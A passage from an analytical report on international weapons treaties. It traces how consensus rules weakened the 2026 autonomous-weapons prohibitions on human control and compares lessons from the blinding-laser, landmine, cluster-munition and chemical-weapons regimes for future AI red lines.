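The United States had applied the same test to "human judgment and control", the central idea of the regulated tier. In 2025 it told the group that this was a new term and not a requirement of humanitarian law, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It also objected to treating judgment and control as a single standard, because states understood the phrase in different ways. The December draft kept the idea and described "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as needed to ensure that the use of autonomous weapons complies with international law.

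In March 2026 the United States proposed replacing "human control" with "good faith human judgement and care". Varella reports that many delegations rejected this as too weak to protect civilians or uphold the law. Pakistan argued that states should ask whether a safeguard meets the challenges of this century, rather than whether its wording already appears in humanitarian law.

In September Pakistan objected to care as a standard because care describes how a person behaves, while control requires that the person can affect what the weapon does. A commander who diligently checked a weapon's settings would have shown care, but that would not be enough under a control standard if the weapon then did something he had no means of preventing.

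The wording could also affect what AI companies allow. Shortly before the March session, the US government pressed Anthropic to change its terms of use, which prohibit using its Claude model in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Anthropic refused, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the government. Under the wording Varella quotes, which she calls "alleged", OpenAI's system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If that wording is accurate, the agreement restricts very little unless some law, regulation or policy requires such control.

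At the final session the chair reversed the phrase to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because it thought the old order suggested continuous human control over a weapon in operation. Norway was very sceptical and said the old wording was already a major concession, according to the United Nations transcript of the debate. Pakistan worried that "control" without "human" in front of it could be read to mean that a machine could control itself.

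Singapore raised a practical difficulty with requiring people to be able to act on their judgments throughout an operation. An air-defence system may have only seconds to respond to an incoming threat, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Norway replied that somebody must be able to apply a judgment to the weapon whenever the law requires one, but that it was not asking for constant control. Norway had reason to press the point, because one draft sentence seemed to make a judgment before activation sufficient, and the law can require a fresh assessment when circumstances change.

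The final report kept the reversed phrase. Türkiye recorded its understanding that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant human control at every phase.

Delegations also disagreed about the list of measures for putting human control into practice. Israel wanted to describe them as tools to use "where appropriate", while Pakistan opposed a menu from which states could choose. The December draft included a limit on the number of engagements a weapon may undertake by itself. The chair's proposal left it out, and Nigeria, Norway and the Red Cross asked for it to be restored. After the session, Norway said that the report contained only some of the measures relevant to human control, and singled out the lack of a requirement that humans authorise material changes to a weapon's mission and targets.

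### Late deletions and the argument for a floor

Brazil and Cuba complained at the September preparatory meeting about both the prohibitions and the loss of predictability and reliability. Austria objected partly to the procedure, saying a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, after three years of work on the text. Panama and Mexico concentrated on the regulated tier. Panama found practical guidance on applying human judgment and control lacking, while Mexico wanted a clearer definition of them and firmer provisions against bias. Panama also insisted that nobody could interpret the report as incompatible with existing prohibitions on indiscriminate weapons, presumably because readers could take a new text's silence on such weapons as permission.

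None of the five had used its veto. Even Cuba, one of the harshest critics, called the weakened text a sufficient foundation for further work. Norway argued for accepting it because the group had only needed a starting point and negotiators could settle the outstanding issues later. Belgium had made the same argument on Thursday, before the last deletions, saying that "the only way to build from here is up".

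An agreed text sets a minimum for later negotiations only if states cannot reopen it, and nothing in the September report prevents them from doing so. The report is not binding, and Türkiye said that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument or serve as the basis for one. A state that insisted on a deletion in September can refuse to restore the clause in the next round, which also requires consensus. The November mandate does not require the experts to include prohibitions.

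The definition of an autonomous weapon is a better example of something to build on. Before the group adopted it, the chair recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function. A government therefore cannot avoid the definition by saying that its weapon was designed mainly for something else. A weapon falls outside the definition if the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen the specific targets, such as a particular enemy formation. The definition applies if they have chosen only a class of targets and the weapon selects which members to attack.

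### Did the regulated tier make the bans easier to trade away?

The weaker prohibitions have two plausible explanations. Supporters may have been more willing to give up bans because they would still get the regulated tier. Alternatively, the consensus rule would have weakened any ban, with or without rules for permitted weapons.

Much of the evidence favours the second explanation. Israel maintained that existing law was sufficient for any weapon with autonomous capabilities, and Russia rejected both additional prohibitions and additional restrictions. Both objections would apply equally to a ban on its own. The chair also gave fairly direct evidence when he explained that he had removed the clause on making and transferring weapons because some delegations would not accept the word "shall".

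The regulated tier shrank at the same time. If opponents had accepted more regulation in exchange for weaker bans, we would expect that tier to have grown or at least held steady. According to Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, campaigners had already complained in 2025 that a few states used the consensus rule to weaken language on both prohibitions and regulations. In WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, the Associated Press similarly wrote of the November conference that any deal made by consensus is likely to rest on the lowest common denominator.

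The consensus rule alone cannot explain why the states that wanted strong bans gave way, because every state had a veto, including them. On Thursday Switzerland called the revised draft the minimum it needed and warned that further deletions could jeopardize the whole package. Brazil said further dilution would be "untenable", and Belgium said much the same. The group then deleted more, and all three let the report pass. They evidently preferred a weak report to none, while the states demanding deletions probably had less to lose from failure.

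The regulated tier may help explain that preference. If the text had consisted only of four bans, losing two would have left little worth adopting. But the report still contained the passages on human judgment and accountability, and Germany, which had also wanted more, could call it "an excellent result". The regulated tier could have had this effect without any government proposing an explicit trade. However, supporters also wanted an agreed document to take to the November conference, which would have given them a reason to accept a weakened ban even without a regulated tier.

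The two-tier structure probably protected the text in one respect. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* says that many delegations defended a broad definition during the 2025 talks because it would not ban every weapon it covered. A separate section would specify which ones to prohibit. Delegations could not have made this argument under a full ban, and every state with weapons it wanted to keep would have had a reason to narrow the definition.

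Records of the informal talks on 3 and 4 September could help show whether a government gave up a ban in exchange for a rule on permitted weapons, or whether opponents refused until the clause was removed. Delegations' instructions would be even more useful if they revealed whether states such as Brazil and Switzerland would have vetoed the same weak prohibitions without a regulated tier attached.

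Other treaties offer a cruder test. If bans negotiated under consensus without a regulated tier lose as much content as bans in two-tier texts, the consensus rule is the likelier cause. If two-tier texts lose their bans even where a majority can outvote the objectors, that would point to the regulated tier. The Geneva record alone points more strongly to the consensus rule, though the regulated tier may have made the losses easier to accept.

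## Blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions

States have tried bans and regulation on three older weapons, each time in a different order. In 1995 they put a ban on blinding lasers and a rule for other lasers into the same protocol. In 1996 they agreed on rules for landmines, and a year later 122 of them signed a full ban. With cluster munitions the full ban came first, in 2008. In 2011 states tried to write a two-tier agreement for those outside the ban, but failed.

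### A narrow ban on blinding lasers

The parties to the CCW adopted the protocol on blinding lasers at their first review conference in October 1995, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996). Article 1 of the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits using laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. It also forbids states to transfer such weapons to anyone. Article 2 regulates laser systems in general, requiring armies to take all feasible precautions against blinding people permanently, including by training their troops.

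Article 1 bans only laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, so it allows a laser built to dazzle a driver for a few minutes and a rangefinder that happens to blind a soldier. It also protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind corrective lenses, so it does not cover a weapon designed solely to blind people looking through binoculars. Article 3 exempts blinding that is a side effect of legitimate laser use, including use against optical equipment. States may also develop, make and store the banned weapons, as long as they do not use or transfer them.

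Some governments and the Red Cross had wanted a wider ban on deliberate blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the laser was designed for. Such a ban would cover a commander who used an ordinary laser rangefinder to blind enemy infantry. Article 1 does not forbid this, because the rangefinder is not designed to blind. But the commander would still break Article 2, which requires him to try to avoid blinding people, so the regulated tier covers some of what the narrow ban leaves out.

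The protocol has 109 parties, according to a UN status entry reproduced in vLex's *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use*. They include all five permanent members of the Security Council, as well as India, Israel and Pakistan. Some states were slow to commit. The United States joined the consensus in 1995 but did not become a party until 2009.

Article 2 probably did not persuade these governments to join. They gave up little by accepting the ban, since no army depended on blinding weapons and the wording did not prohibit rangefinders, target designators or anti-sensor lasers. Armies may have wanted reassurance that they could keep this equipment, but Article 3 provides that through an exemption rather than regulation. The protocol shows that the major military powers will join a ban on a weapon they hardly need, but it is much weaker evidence on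 whether regulation can persuade them to give up one they value.

### The landmine rules of 1996

Landmines were a harder case because armies had millions of them and planned their defences around them. In May 1996 the CCW's parties agreed by consensus to replace a weak 1980 protocol on mines with a stricter, two-tier version, usually called Amended Protocol II.

The prohibited tier covers antipersonnel mines that deminers cannot find with ordinary equipment. The protocol's technical annex requires a mine to give a detector at least as strong a signal as a single 8-gram piece of iron. The annex is printed in *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a collection of the treaty texts from the Geneva demining centre GICHD. The protocol also bans mines that explode when a standard detector passes over them.

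The regulated tier permits detectable antipersonnel mines on conditions that depend on how soldiers lay them. Soldiers who place mines by hand can use either mines that destroy themselves or long-lasting mines inside a marked, monitored area that a fence or other barrier closes to civilians. They must clear the long-lasting mines before they leave, unless they hand the area to another state that accepts the same duties. The protocol suspends the duties to maintain the barrier and monitor the area if enemy action makes them impossible to carry out.

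Mines scattered by artillery or dropped from aircraft, presumably including drones, must always meet the self-destruction standard. No more than 10 per cent may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. They must also have a backup feature, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. In a field of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 could remain after 30 days and up to 10 could still kill someone after 120 days.

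States could postpone meeting the detectability and self-destruction requirements for up to nine years after the protocol entered into force, and China, Pakistan and Russia did so. Gilligan's model allows such unequal terms. The protocol also let every party keep making and storing mines.

### The full ban of 1997

Governments and campaigners who thought these rules too weak negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty outside the CCW, under Canada's leadership. The treaty prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of all antipersonnel mines. It also requires members to destroy their stocks within four years, clear mined land and help victims.

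The negotiators could adopt the text by a two-thirds vote, so no single government could block it. The United States asked for changes, including an exception for the Korean Peninsula, then withdrew its proposals when other governments would not accept them. Blanchard and Goussac cite this withdrawal as a factor in the treaty's adoption. The final treaty did not include the changes, and the United States did not join it.

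The full ban has more members than the 1996 protocol. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts 162 parties to the ban, even after five recent withdrawals, while the protocol has a little over 100. One reason is that many small states without a mine industry joined the ban but never joined the CCW. The ban has also led 94 members to eliminate stockpiles that together held over 55 million mines, which the 1996 protocol did not require.

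The 1996 protocol won more support than the full ban among the states that matter most to a rule on mines. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and the United States all accepted the protocol but have stayed out of the ban. The United Nations' *Siem Reap Angkor* (2025), a document for the ban's members, collects these seven states' most recent official explanations for staying out, some of which are quite old.

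| State | Stated position on the full ban |
|---|---|
| China | Accepts the ban's principles but has not joined (2018) |
| India | Cites its long borders and wants effective alternatives to mines first (2022) |
| Israel | Relies on minefields to keep infiltrators out (2023) |
| Pakistan | Says its security requires mines and prefers the "balanced" 1996 protocol (2023) |
| Russia | Says it is working on technical, organisational and financial problems (2017) |
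| South Korea | Cites the security situation on the Korean Peninsula (2025) |
| United States | Would follow the ban's main provisions outside Korea (2022, since reversed) |

The 1996 protocol did influence some of these states. Pakistan says it has produced only detectable mines since January 1997. But membership has not prevented large-scale use. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025*, the annual survey by the main campaign against mines, reports that Russia has contaminated vast tracts of Ukraine since 2022. Iran, Myanmar and North Korea have also used mines recently and belong to neither treaty, so even the weaker agreement failed to attract some of the worst users.

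General Assembly votes are a misleading measure of support here too. Fifteen of the 31 states then outside the landmine ban voted for the 2024 resolution promoting it, according to the United Nations document. China was one of them, and so was Myanmar, whose armed forces have laid mines every year since the campaign began its surveys in 1999.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

No state had left the Mine Ban Treaty before 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then ended their membership on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. In *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, Abramson (2026) calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. The withdrawals reduced the number of NATO's 32 members in the treaty from 31 to 26.

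All five governments cited the threat from Russia. The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states said that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Latvia's armed forces, however, had concluded in January 2024 that the country should stay in the treaty, and their commander said that more modern weapons could do the same job. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was no current military need to leave, ICBL-CMC reports. Finland's armed forces had said in 2022 that they did not regard antipersonnel mines as a critical capability.

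The treaty's exit rule helps explain why these states left anyway. A member can withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. The wartime rule applies to Ukraine, which declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty during its war with Russia. The other members rejected this, concluding that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" (Norwegian People's Aid, *States Parties Affirm*). Delval and Rogers (2026), in *Legality and Reality*, a brief from an Estonian defence institute, argue that Russia's other neighbours left while they could still do so lawfully.

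Of the five, Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million new mines, starting in 2026, and Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

The five departing states are still bound by the 1996 protocol, a separate treaty that all of them had joined, because their withdrawal notices concerned only the ban. Leaving the protocol requires a year's notice. Finland has said that its other obligations under international law remain in force, according to European Interest's *Finland withdraws from Ottawa Convention to enhance its defence capabilities*. Under the protocol, the new Polish and Finnish mines must be detectable, and each must either destroy itself or lie in a marked and guarded area. Delval and Rogers write that the Baltic states plan to lay mines only if fighting breaks out.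 Soldiers would struggle to fence a minefield during an invasion, so self-destructing mines would be easier to use within the rules.

A regulated agreement is useful alongside a full ban because a state that leaves the ban falls back on the 1996 rules, which are stricter than general humanitarian law. The fallback may also have made leaving easier, since a government could say it was still a responsible user of mines. But there is little sign that this affected the decisions. The five governments' public arguments were about Russia and the needs of their armies.

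Security threats do not always lead states to reject the landmine ban. Lebanon had for years cited its security situation as a reason not to join, but it joined in May 2026, during an armed conflict, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). Lebanon is heavily contaminated with mines and says it has never produced or exported them, so it had more to gain from the ban and less to give up than Poland or Finland did.

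### The cluster munitions ban

A cluster munition opens in mid-air and releases between a dozen and a few hundred smaller bombs, according to Global Issues' *U.S. Leads Challenge to Ban on Cluster Munitions* (2011). Many of these bombs fail to explode on landing and then behave like landmines. Israel's use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006 is widely thought to have spurred negotiations for a ban.

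CCW discussions of cluster munitions had produced no result, so Norway began separate negotiations for a treaty. In response, the United States dropped its opposition to negotiations in the CCW in 2007 and called for a negotiating mandate there, according to *Cluster munitions and the CCW*, a briefing by Article 36, a British campaign group. The prospect of a ban had made regulation more attractive to the United States, which had previously wanted neither.

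The Convention on Cluster Munitions followed in 2008. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions, but its definition excludes some advanced munitions. To be excluded, a munition must contain fewer than ten submunitions, and each submunition must be heavy, able to find and attack a single target, and equipped with electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features. The convention also lets members fight alongside allies that still use cluster munitions. Blanchard and Goussac report that British support for the draft helped to attract other states with stockpiles.

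By 2011, 108 countries had signed the convention and 56 had ratified it, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions*. It now has about 110 parties. Lithuania left in March 2025, also for security reasons. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and the United States never joined. These are the same seven countries that accepted only regulation of landmines.

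### The draft protocol of 2011

The CCW talks continued after the ban was complete. In 2010 their chair, the Filipino diplomat Jesus Domingo, proposed a protocol that would ban certain munitions made before 1980. By the CCW's review conference in November 2011, the draft treated cluster munitions differently depending on their age and reliability.

| Type of cluster munition | Treatment in the draft protocol |
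|---|---|
| Made before 1980 | Banned immediately |
| Made later, with a failure rate below 1 per cent | Permitted indefinitely |
| Made later, with one safeguard, such as a self-destruct device | Permitted indefinitely |
| Made later, with no safeguard | Permitted for a long transition period |

The immediate ban would have applied only to weapons already more than thirty years old, many of which armies would have retired soon anyway. Human Rights Watch (2011) estimated at the conference that states outside the full ban could have kept using about two-thirds of their existing stocks.

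The chair needed consensus on the draft protocol on cluster munitions. Article 36's *Strong resistance to US-led effort to permit cluster bomb use* reports that, at the start of the conference, 29 states endorsed a statement that there was no agreement on the text. The chair then revised it, but Goose (2011), speaking for campaigners in *Statement on Chair's First Revised Draft CCW Protocol on Cluster Munitions*, called the changes "minimal and marginal". Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Bombs* (2011) reports that more than 50 states said on 25 November that there was still no consensus, and that the draft failed.

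Most of the opposition came from states that had joined or signed the full ban, which made up 76 of the CCW's parties at the time, or two-thirds. Ecuador also complained that some states had been treated as "key players" in the negotiations while the objections of others were ignored, according to the United Nations summary record.

The draft might have failed even without opposition from the ban's supporters, because states outside the ban also objected to it. The Arms Control Association reports that Pakistan, which makes cluster munitions, called the 1980 cutoff "arbitrary" and "discriminatory", and that India had reservations about the text. A cutoff by date favours countries whose stocks are mostly new over those that rely on old ones.

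Members of the ban were also divided over the draft. Ireland told the conference that an earlier version was an acceptable basis for negotiations, though it disliked the 1980 cutoff and the long transition, according to another United Nations record. The Irish government later told its parliament, the Oireachtas (2012), that it had seen value in strong, binding commitments for states that could not yet join the ban, provided the two treaties were compatible. A small group of ban members endorsed the draft. Britain had earlier expressed some support for a protocol but said nothing in the official sessions, according to Article 36's *CCW Review Conference ends with rejection of US-backed proposal for Protocol*.

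Austria, Mexico and Norway had proposed an alternative text in August as a compromise. It used more general language and did not define cluster munitions, so that states inside and outside the ban could both accept it. The three countries stressed that the text did not reflect their national positions, the Arms Control Association reports. Its vague wording might have protected the ban from a weaker competing agreement, but it would also have required states with large stockpiles to give up less.

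### The argument that regulation legitimises weapons

Opponents of the draft thought a weak protocol would be worse than none. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, who chaired the international campaign against cluster munitions, accused the draft's backers of trying to create a law "explicitly permitting these weapons", according to Article 36's *Global public outcry at US plans to allow use of cluster bombs*.

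States outside the ban could already use cluster munitions, subject to the general rules of humanitarian law, so the draft would not have given them any new legal permission. Members of the ban would have remained bound by it. The damage campaigners feared was political. A government criticised for using a newer munition could have replied that it was obeying a United Nations treaty. It could have added that the ban's own members had not blocked the treaty, since the CCW works by consensus.

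Supporters of the protocol answered that it would have bound the states with the largest stocks, which the full ban did not. The United States said that it alone would have to give up 100 million submunitions, more than all the members of the ban combined. Human Rights Watch (2011) disputed this, estimating that the ban's supporters had held closer to 200 million and had already destroyed more than 60 million of them. Even so, the American cut would have been about half the size of those supporters' original stocks. The campaigners had a better reply, which was that most of the large holders' weapons would have stayed legal. They added that the negotiators of the full ban had already considered and rejected exceptions for low failure rates and safeguards.

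The supporters' case looks somewhat stronger with hindsight. In 2008 the US Defense Department told its forces to stop using, after 2018, cluster munitions that left more than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded, but it dropped that deadline in 2017. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. No treaty specifically limiting the use of cluster munitions bound any of the three countries. A protocol might have made the American reversal harder, although its long transition and generous exceptions would have left all three with plenty of weapons they could use.

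Landmines provide some evidence on whether regulation legitimises what it permits. India and Pakistan both cite the 1996 protocol when they explain why they have not joined the full ban. India says the protocol takes account of the defence needs of states with long and difficult borders. This fits the campaigners' argument, since membership of the weaker treaty gives both governments a respectable reason to refuse the stronger one.

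Egypt and Iran do not belong to the 1996 protocol, yet they reject the landmine ban for almost the same reason as India and Pakistan. Iran says states with long land borders need mines to defend them, and Egypt says the ban neglects the legitimate use of mines for border protection. The protocol probably helps India and Pakistan justify their position, but it is unlikely to be the cause. Regulation in 1996 also did not prevent 122 states from signing a full ban the following year.

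The theory also assumes that a full ban puts pressure on the states outside it if there is no weaker alternative. Many of these states' moratoriums on exporting mines began before the Mine Ban Treaty, which weakens them as evidence that campaigners can cite. Egypt says its moratorium dates to the 1980s, the United States began one in 1992 and Israel in 1994. The American policy of 2022, which would have applied most of the ban outside Korea, is a better example of outside pressure, but the Biden administration contradicted it within three years by sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine.

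### How the order affected support

Supporters of full bans accepted weak rules for landmines in 1996 but rejected them for cluster munitions in 2011, although the CCW worked by consensus both times. In 1996 the alternative to the new mine rules was the 1980 protocol, so even modest rules were an improvement. In 2011 ban supporters compared the draft rules with a treaty that had already outlawed the weapons the draft would permit. They could also reject the draft without losing that treaty.

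The order in which regulation and a ban came made much less difference to the large military powers. They accepted regulation of mines before there was a ban, and several of them sought regulation of cluster munitions after there was one, but they joined neither full ban. The prospect of other states acting without it led the United States to change its position on cluster munitions. Supporters of a ban may therefore gain something by starting negotiations elsewhere, even if they would settle for a two-tier agreement. But they have to offer that compromise before the ban is finished, because their own side may refuse it afterward.

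For AI red lines, regulating first would avoid the problem that defeated the 2011 draft, because nobody could say that the rules weakened an existing ban. States that later abandoned a prohibition would also still have some obligations. The risk is that the ban never follows. The landmine ban followed within eighteen months, but only because a large group of governments was ready to proceed without the major powers. A treaty on frontier AI without the United States and China would leave out the countries where most of the leading developers work.

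These cases do not show whether the consensus rule or the regulated tier weakened the prohibitions in the autonomous weapons talks. The strict bans on landmines and cluster munitions came from negotiations that had neither, while the narrower prohibitions on lasers and mines and the failed draft on cluster munitions came from negotiations that had both. A strict ban combined with a regulated tier would be more informative, especially if its adoption had required consensus.

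## The Chemical Weapons Convention and its rules for civilian industry

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention combines a strict ban with a regulated tier. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where every member has a veto, finished the text in 1992 after more than a decade of talks. The main alternative was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war but allowed states to make and store them.

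The 1996 landmine rules permit some mines, but the Chemical Weapons Convention bans all chemical weapons and regulates the factories and laboratories that could make them.

### A ban defined by purpose

Negotiators could not ban all poisonous chemicals, because industry needs many of them. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. The official text, the *Chemical Weapons Convention* from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), therefore defines a weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. The OPCW carries out inspections under the treaty.

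The Convention permits toxic chemicals only for peaceful purposes such as industry, farming, research and medicine, and for protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not rely on toxicity, and law enforcement. A waterworks may hold chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but the same chlorine in a bomb is a chemical weapon, even though it is not on any of the treaty's lists of chemicals.

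Members promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, make, store, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they have. They cannot attach reservations to the treaty's articles, so no government can join and exempt itself from part of the ban.

### The three schedules

The treaty sorts the chemicals that most concern inspectors into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much civilian industry uses them. A fourth category covers large plants that make other organic chemicals. vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, which reproduces American rules, explains that declaring these plants helps identify facilities capable of producing chemical weapons or their ingredients.

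| Category | Examples | Declaration required above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | 100 g, or any amount made for protective purposes | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2 | BZ (an incapacitating agent), thiodiglycol | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
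| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

Only Schedule 1 has a ceiling on production. A state may hold no more than 1 tonne of these chemicals in total, and acquire no more than 1 tonne in a year, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It must make most of them at a single small facility whose reaction vessels hold no more than 100 litres each. For the other categories, thresholds determine which plants file declarations and receive inspectors, much as some proposals for frontier AI use computing power to determine which models to regulate. A chemical intended for an attack is a chemical weapon in any quantity, so even a kilogram of phosgene would count, although the threshold for phosgene is 30 tonnes.

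Inspections become lighter further down the lists. A Schedule 2 plant gets at least 48 hours' notice, and inspectors may stay for up to 96 hours. A Schedule 3 plant gets 120 hours' notice, and the visit lasts at most 24 hours. The treaty also caps routine inspections in the two lowest categories. Each year, a country can receive at most three plus 5 per cent of the number of sites it has declared in those categories, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 1,000 such sites would therefore have at most 2 per cent of them inspected in a year.

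### One chemical under the rules

Thiodiglycol illustrates how the tiers work together. Haz-Map, a database of hazardous substances, lists it as a solvent for textile dyes, an ingredient of ballpoint ink and a precursor to mustard gas. The Christian Science Monitor's *Introducing THIODIGLYCOL a versatile product with a good balance of properties* (1988) reproduced a trade advertisement for the chemical and called the ready sale of such products a major obstacle to stopping the spread of chemical weapons.

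Suppose an ink factory uses thiodiglycol. The Schedule 2 rules, reprinted in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, treat it differently as its consumption rises:

- At 800 kilograms a year, the factory files no declaration of its own, but its government still reports national totals for the chemical, including imports and exports by country.
- At 6 tonnes, the government must declare the site every year, with the quantities and what the factory uses them for.
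- At 15 tonnes, inspectors also visit. They take samples to check for undeclared chemicals, such as mustard gas itself, and can examine records to make sure that nobody has diverted the thiodiglycol.

The treaty does not require the factory to get permission before it starts work, so these are safety obligations rather than licensing. Schedule 1 is closer to licensing, because a government must approve the facilities that make more than laboratory quantities. A university may make 50 grams of mustard gas a year for medical research without declaring it, but a defence laboratory that wants the same amount to test gas masks has to get it from an approved and declared facility.

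The thresholds leave a gap because a company could use 900 kilograms at each of several sites and declare none of them. Inspectors would then have to rely on national totals, which they can compare with the exports other governments report.

### What states and firms got in return

The convention offers its members easier trade by barring restrictions among them that conflict with the treaty and impede peaceful trade in chemicals. A group of mostly Western exporters still coordinates export controls that affect some members, and developing countries have long complained about these controls.

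The penalties for staying out of the convention are clearer. Members may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members, and the WTO's *International export regulations and controls* notes that the recipient may not pass them on to a third country. Since 2000, the members-only rule has also applied to Schedule 2 chemicals. A non-member can still buy Schedule 3 chemicals, but its government must certify who will use them and for what.

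These restrictions hurt non-members more as membership grows. In the treaty's first years, a non-member could still find many suppliers of thiodiglycol in other countries that had not joined. Today it could lawfully buy the chemical only from the other three non-members.

Chemical companies therefore had a commercial reason to want their governments inside. The main American industry association lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty in 1997, despite the cost of declarations and inspections. Firms also had trade secrets to protect, and the treaty contains several safeguards for them:

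- Inspectors must work in the least intrusive way that still does the job, and the host government can point out sensitive equipment that has nothing to do with the inspection.
- Their reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance.
- Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the organisation.

The OPCW can discipline an inspector who leaks a company's formula, but the treaty exempts the organisation itself from liability, so the company would struggle to recover its losses.

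Members also get a promise of help if anyone attacks or threatens them with chemical weapons. This fits Bernauer and colleagues' finding that assistance attracts members to environmental treaties. But the chemical treaty offers all these benefits together, so we cannot tell from its membership which mattered most.

### Who joined and who stayed out

The convention had 193 parties when its annual conference opened on 23 November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. According to OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan* (2025), four states remain outside the convention. Israel signed in 1993 but has not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have neither signed nor ratified.

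The Chemical Weapons Convention's members include China, India, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, none of which has joined the full bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Russia and the United States had by far the largest declared stockpiles of chemical weapons and have destroyed them. In doing so, they gave up far more than any army gave up by accepting the ban on blinding lasers.

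The regulated tier explains only part of the convention's wide support. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks, which were expensive to guard and of doubtful military value. But a government that destroys its own weapons wants to know that its rivals are not secretly making new ones in a pesticide plant. Inspecting civilian industry partly addresses that concern, which a prohibition alone would have left unaddressed.

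Trade benefits have limits too. Egypt and Israel have stayed out despite more than two decades of trade restrictions, and Egypt has long tied its decision to Israel's nuclear weapons. Syria joined in 2013 because the United States was threatening military action after a sarin attack near Damascus. Global Issues' *Even if Syria Complies on Chemical Arms, Six Others Still at Large* (2013) describes the American and Russian proposal that Syria give up its weapons under the convention instead.

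Syria was a party to the convention, but OPCW (2026) concluded that its former government had withheld information about the extent of its chemical weapons programme. Routine inspections had depended on what that government chose to declare. Working with Syria's new authorities, OPCW teams visited eight undeclared locations in November 2025 and January 2026. A sample from an earlier visit to one of them had tested positive for a chemical warfare agent. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* reports that 42 munitions were destroyed in August 2026 as part of the cleanup.

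### Did the permitted uses weaken the ban?

The law-enforcement exception is the best evidence that they did. Police forces wanted to keep tear gas, so the treaty permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control" but forbids riot control agents as a method of warfare. The word "including" suggests that police may use other chemicals, but the treaty does not specify which. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an incapacitating gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. If governments could develop such gases for the police, they could also keep the expertise and equipment to use them in war.

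In 2021, members narrowed the exception by deciding, over Russian opposition, that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. *OPCW*, Quinn's summary of that year's conference, covers its roll-call votes. Members could overrule Russia because the treaty tells them to seek consensus but allows two-thirds of those voting to decide if 24 more hours of talks fail. In the CCW, Russia's objection would have been enough to block the decision.

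The decision did not affect ordinary tear gas. In November 2026 Britain endorsed a Ukrainian report accusing Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield and asked the OPCW to identify those responsible, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Russia denies using chemical weapons. If the accusation is right, Russia broke the ban, but the exception made the violation easier, because an army can draw on a chemical its government may lawfully make and store.

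This problem comes from permitting a use, and it would exist without any inspection of industry. The rules are least demanding here. Members have to tell the OPCW which riot control chemicals they hold, but not how much of each. Requiring them to declare quantities would make it harder to move police supplies to the front unnoticed, so in this case more regulation would probably strengthen the ban.

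Another weakness is that a list of banned substances can go out of date. Britain says Russian operatives used a Novichok nerve agent in England in 2018, in an attack that led to the death of Dawn Sturgess. The convention's schedules did not include Novichoks at the time. The attack was still illegal, because the convention's definition of a chemical weapon covers any toxic chemical that somebody intends as a weapon. But the omission mattered for inspection, since the Schedule 1 limits and declaration requirements did not apply to Novichoks.

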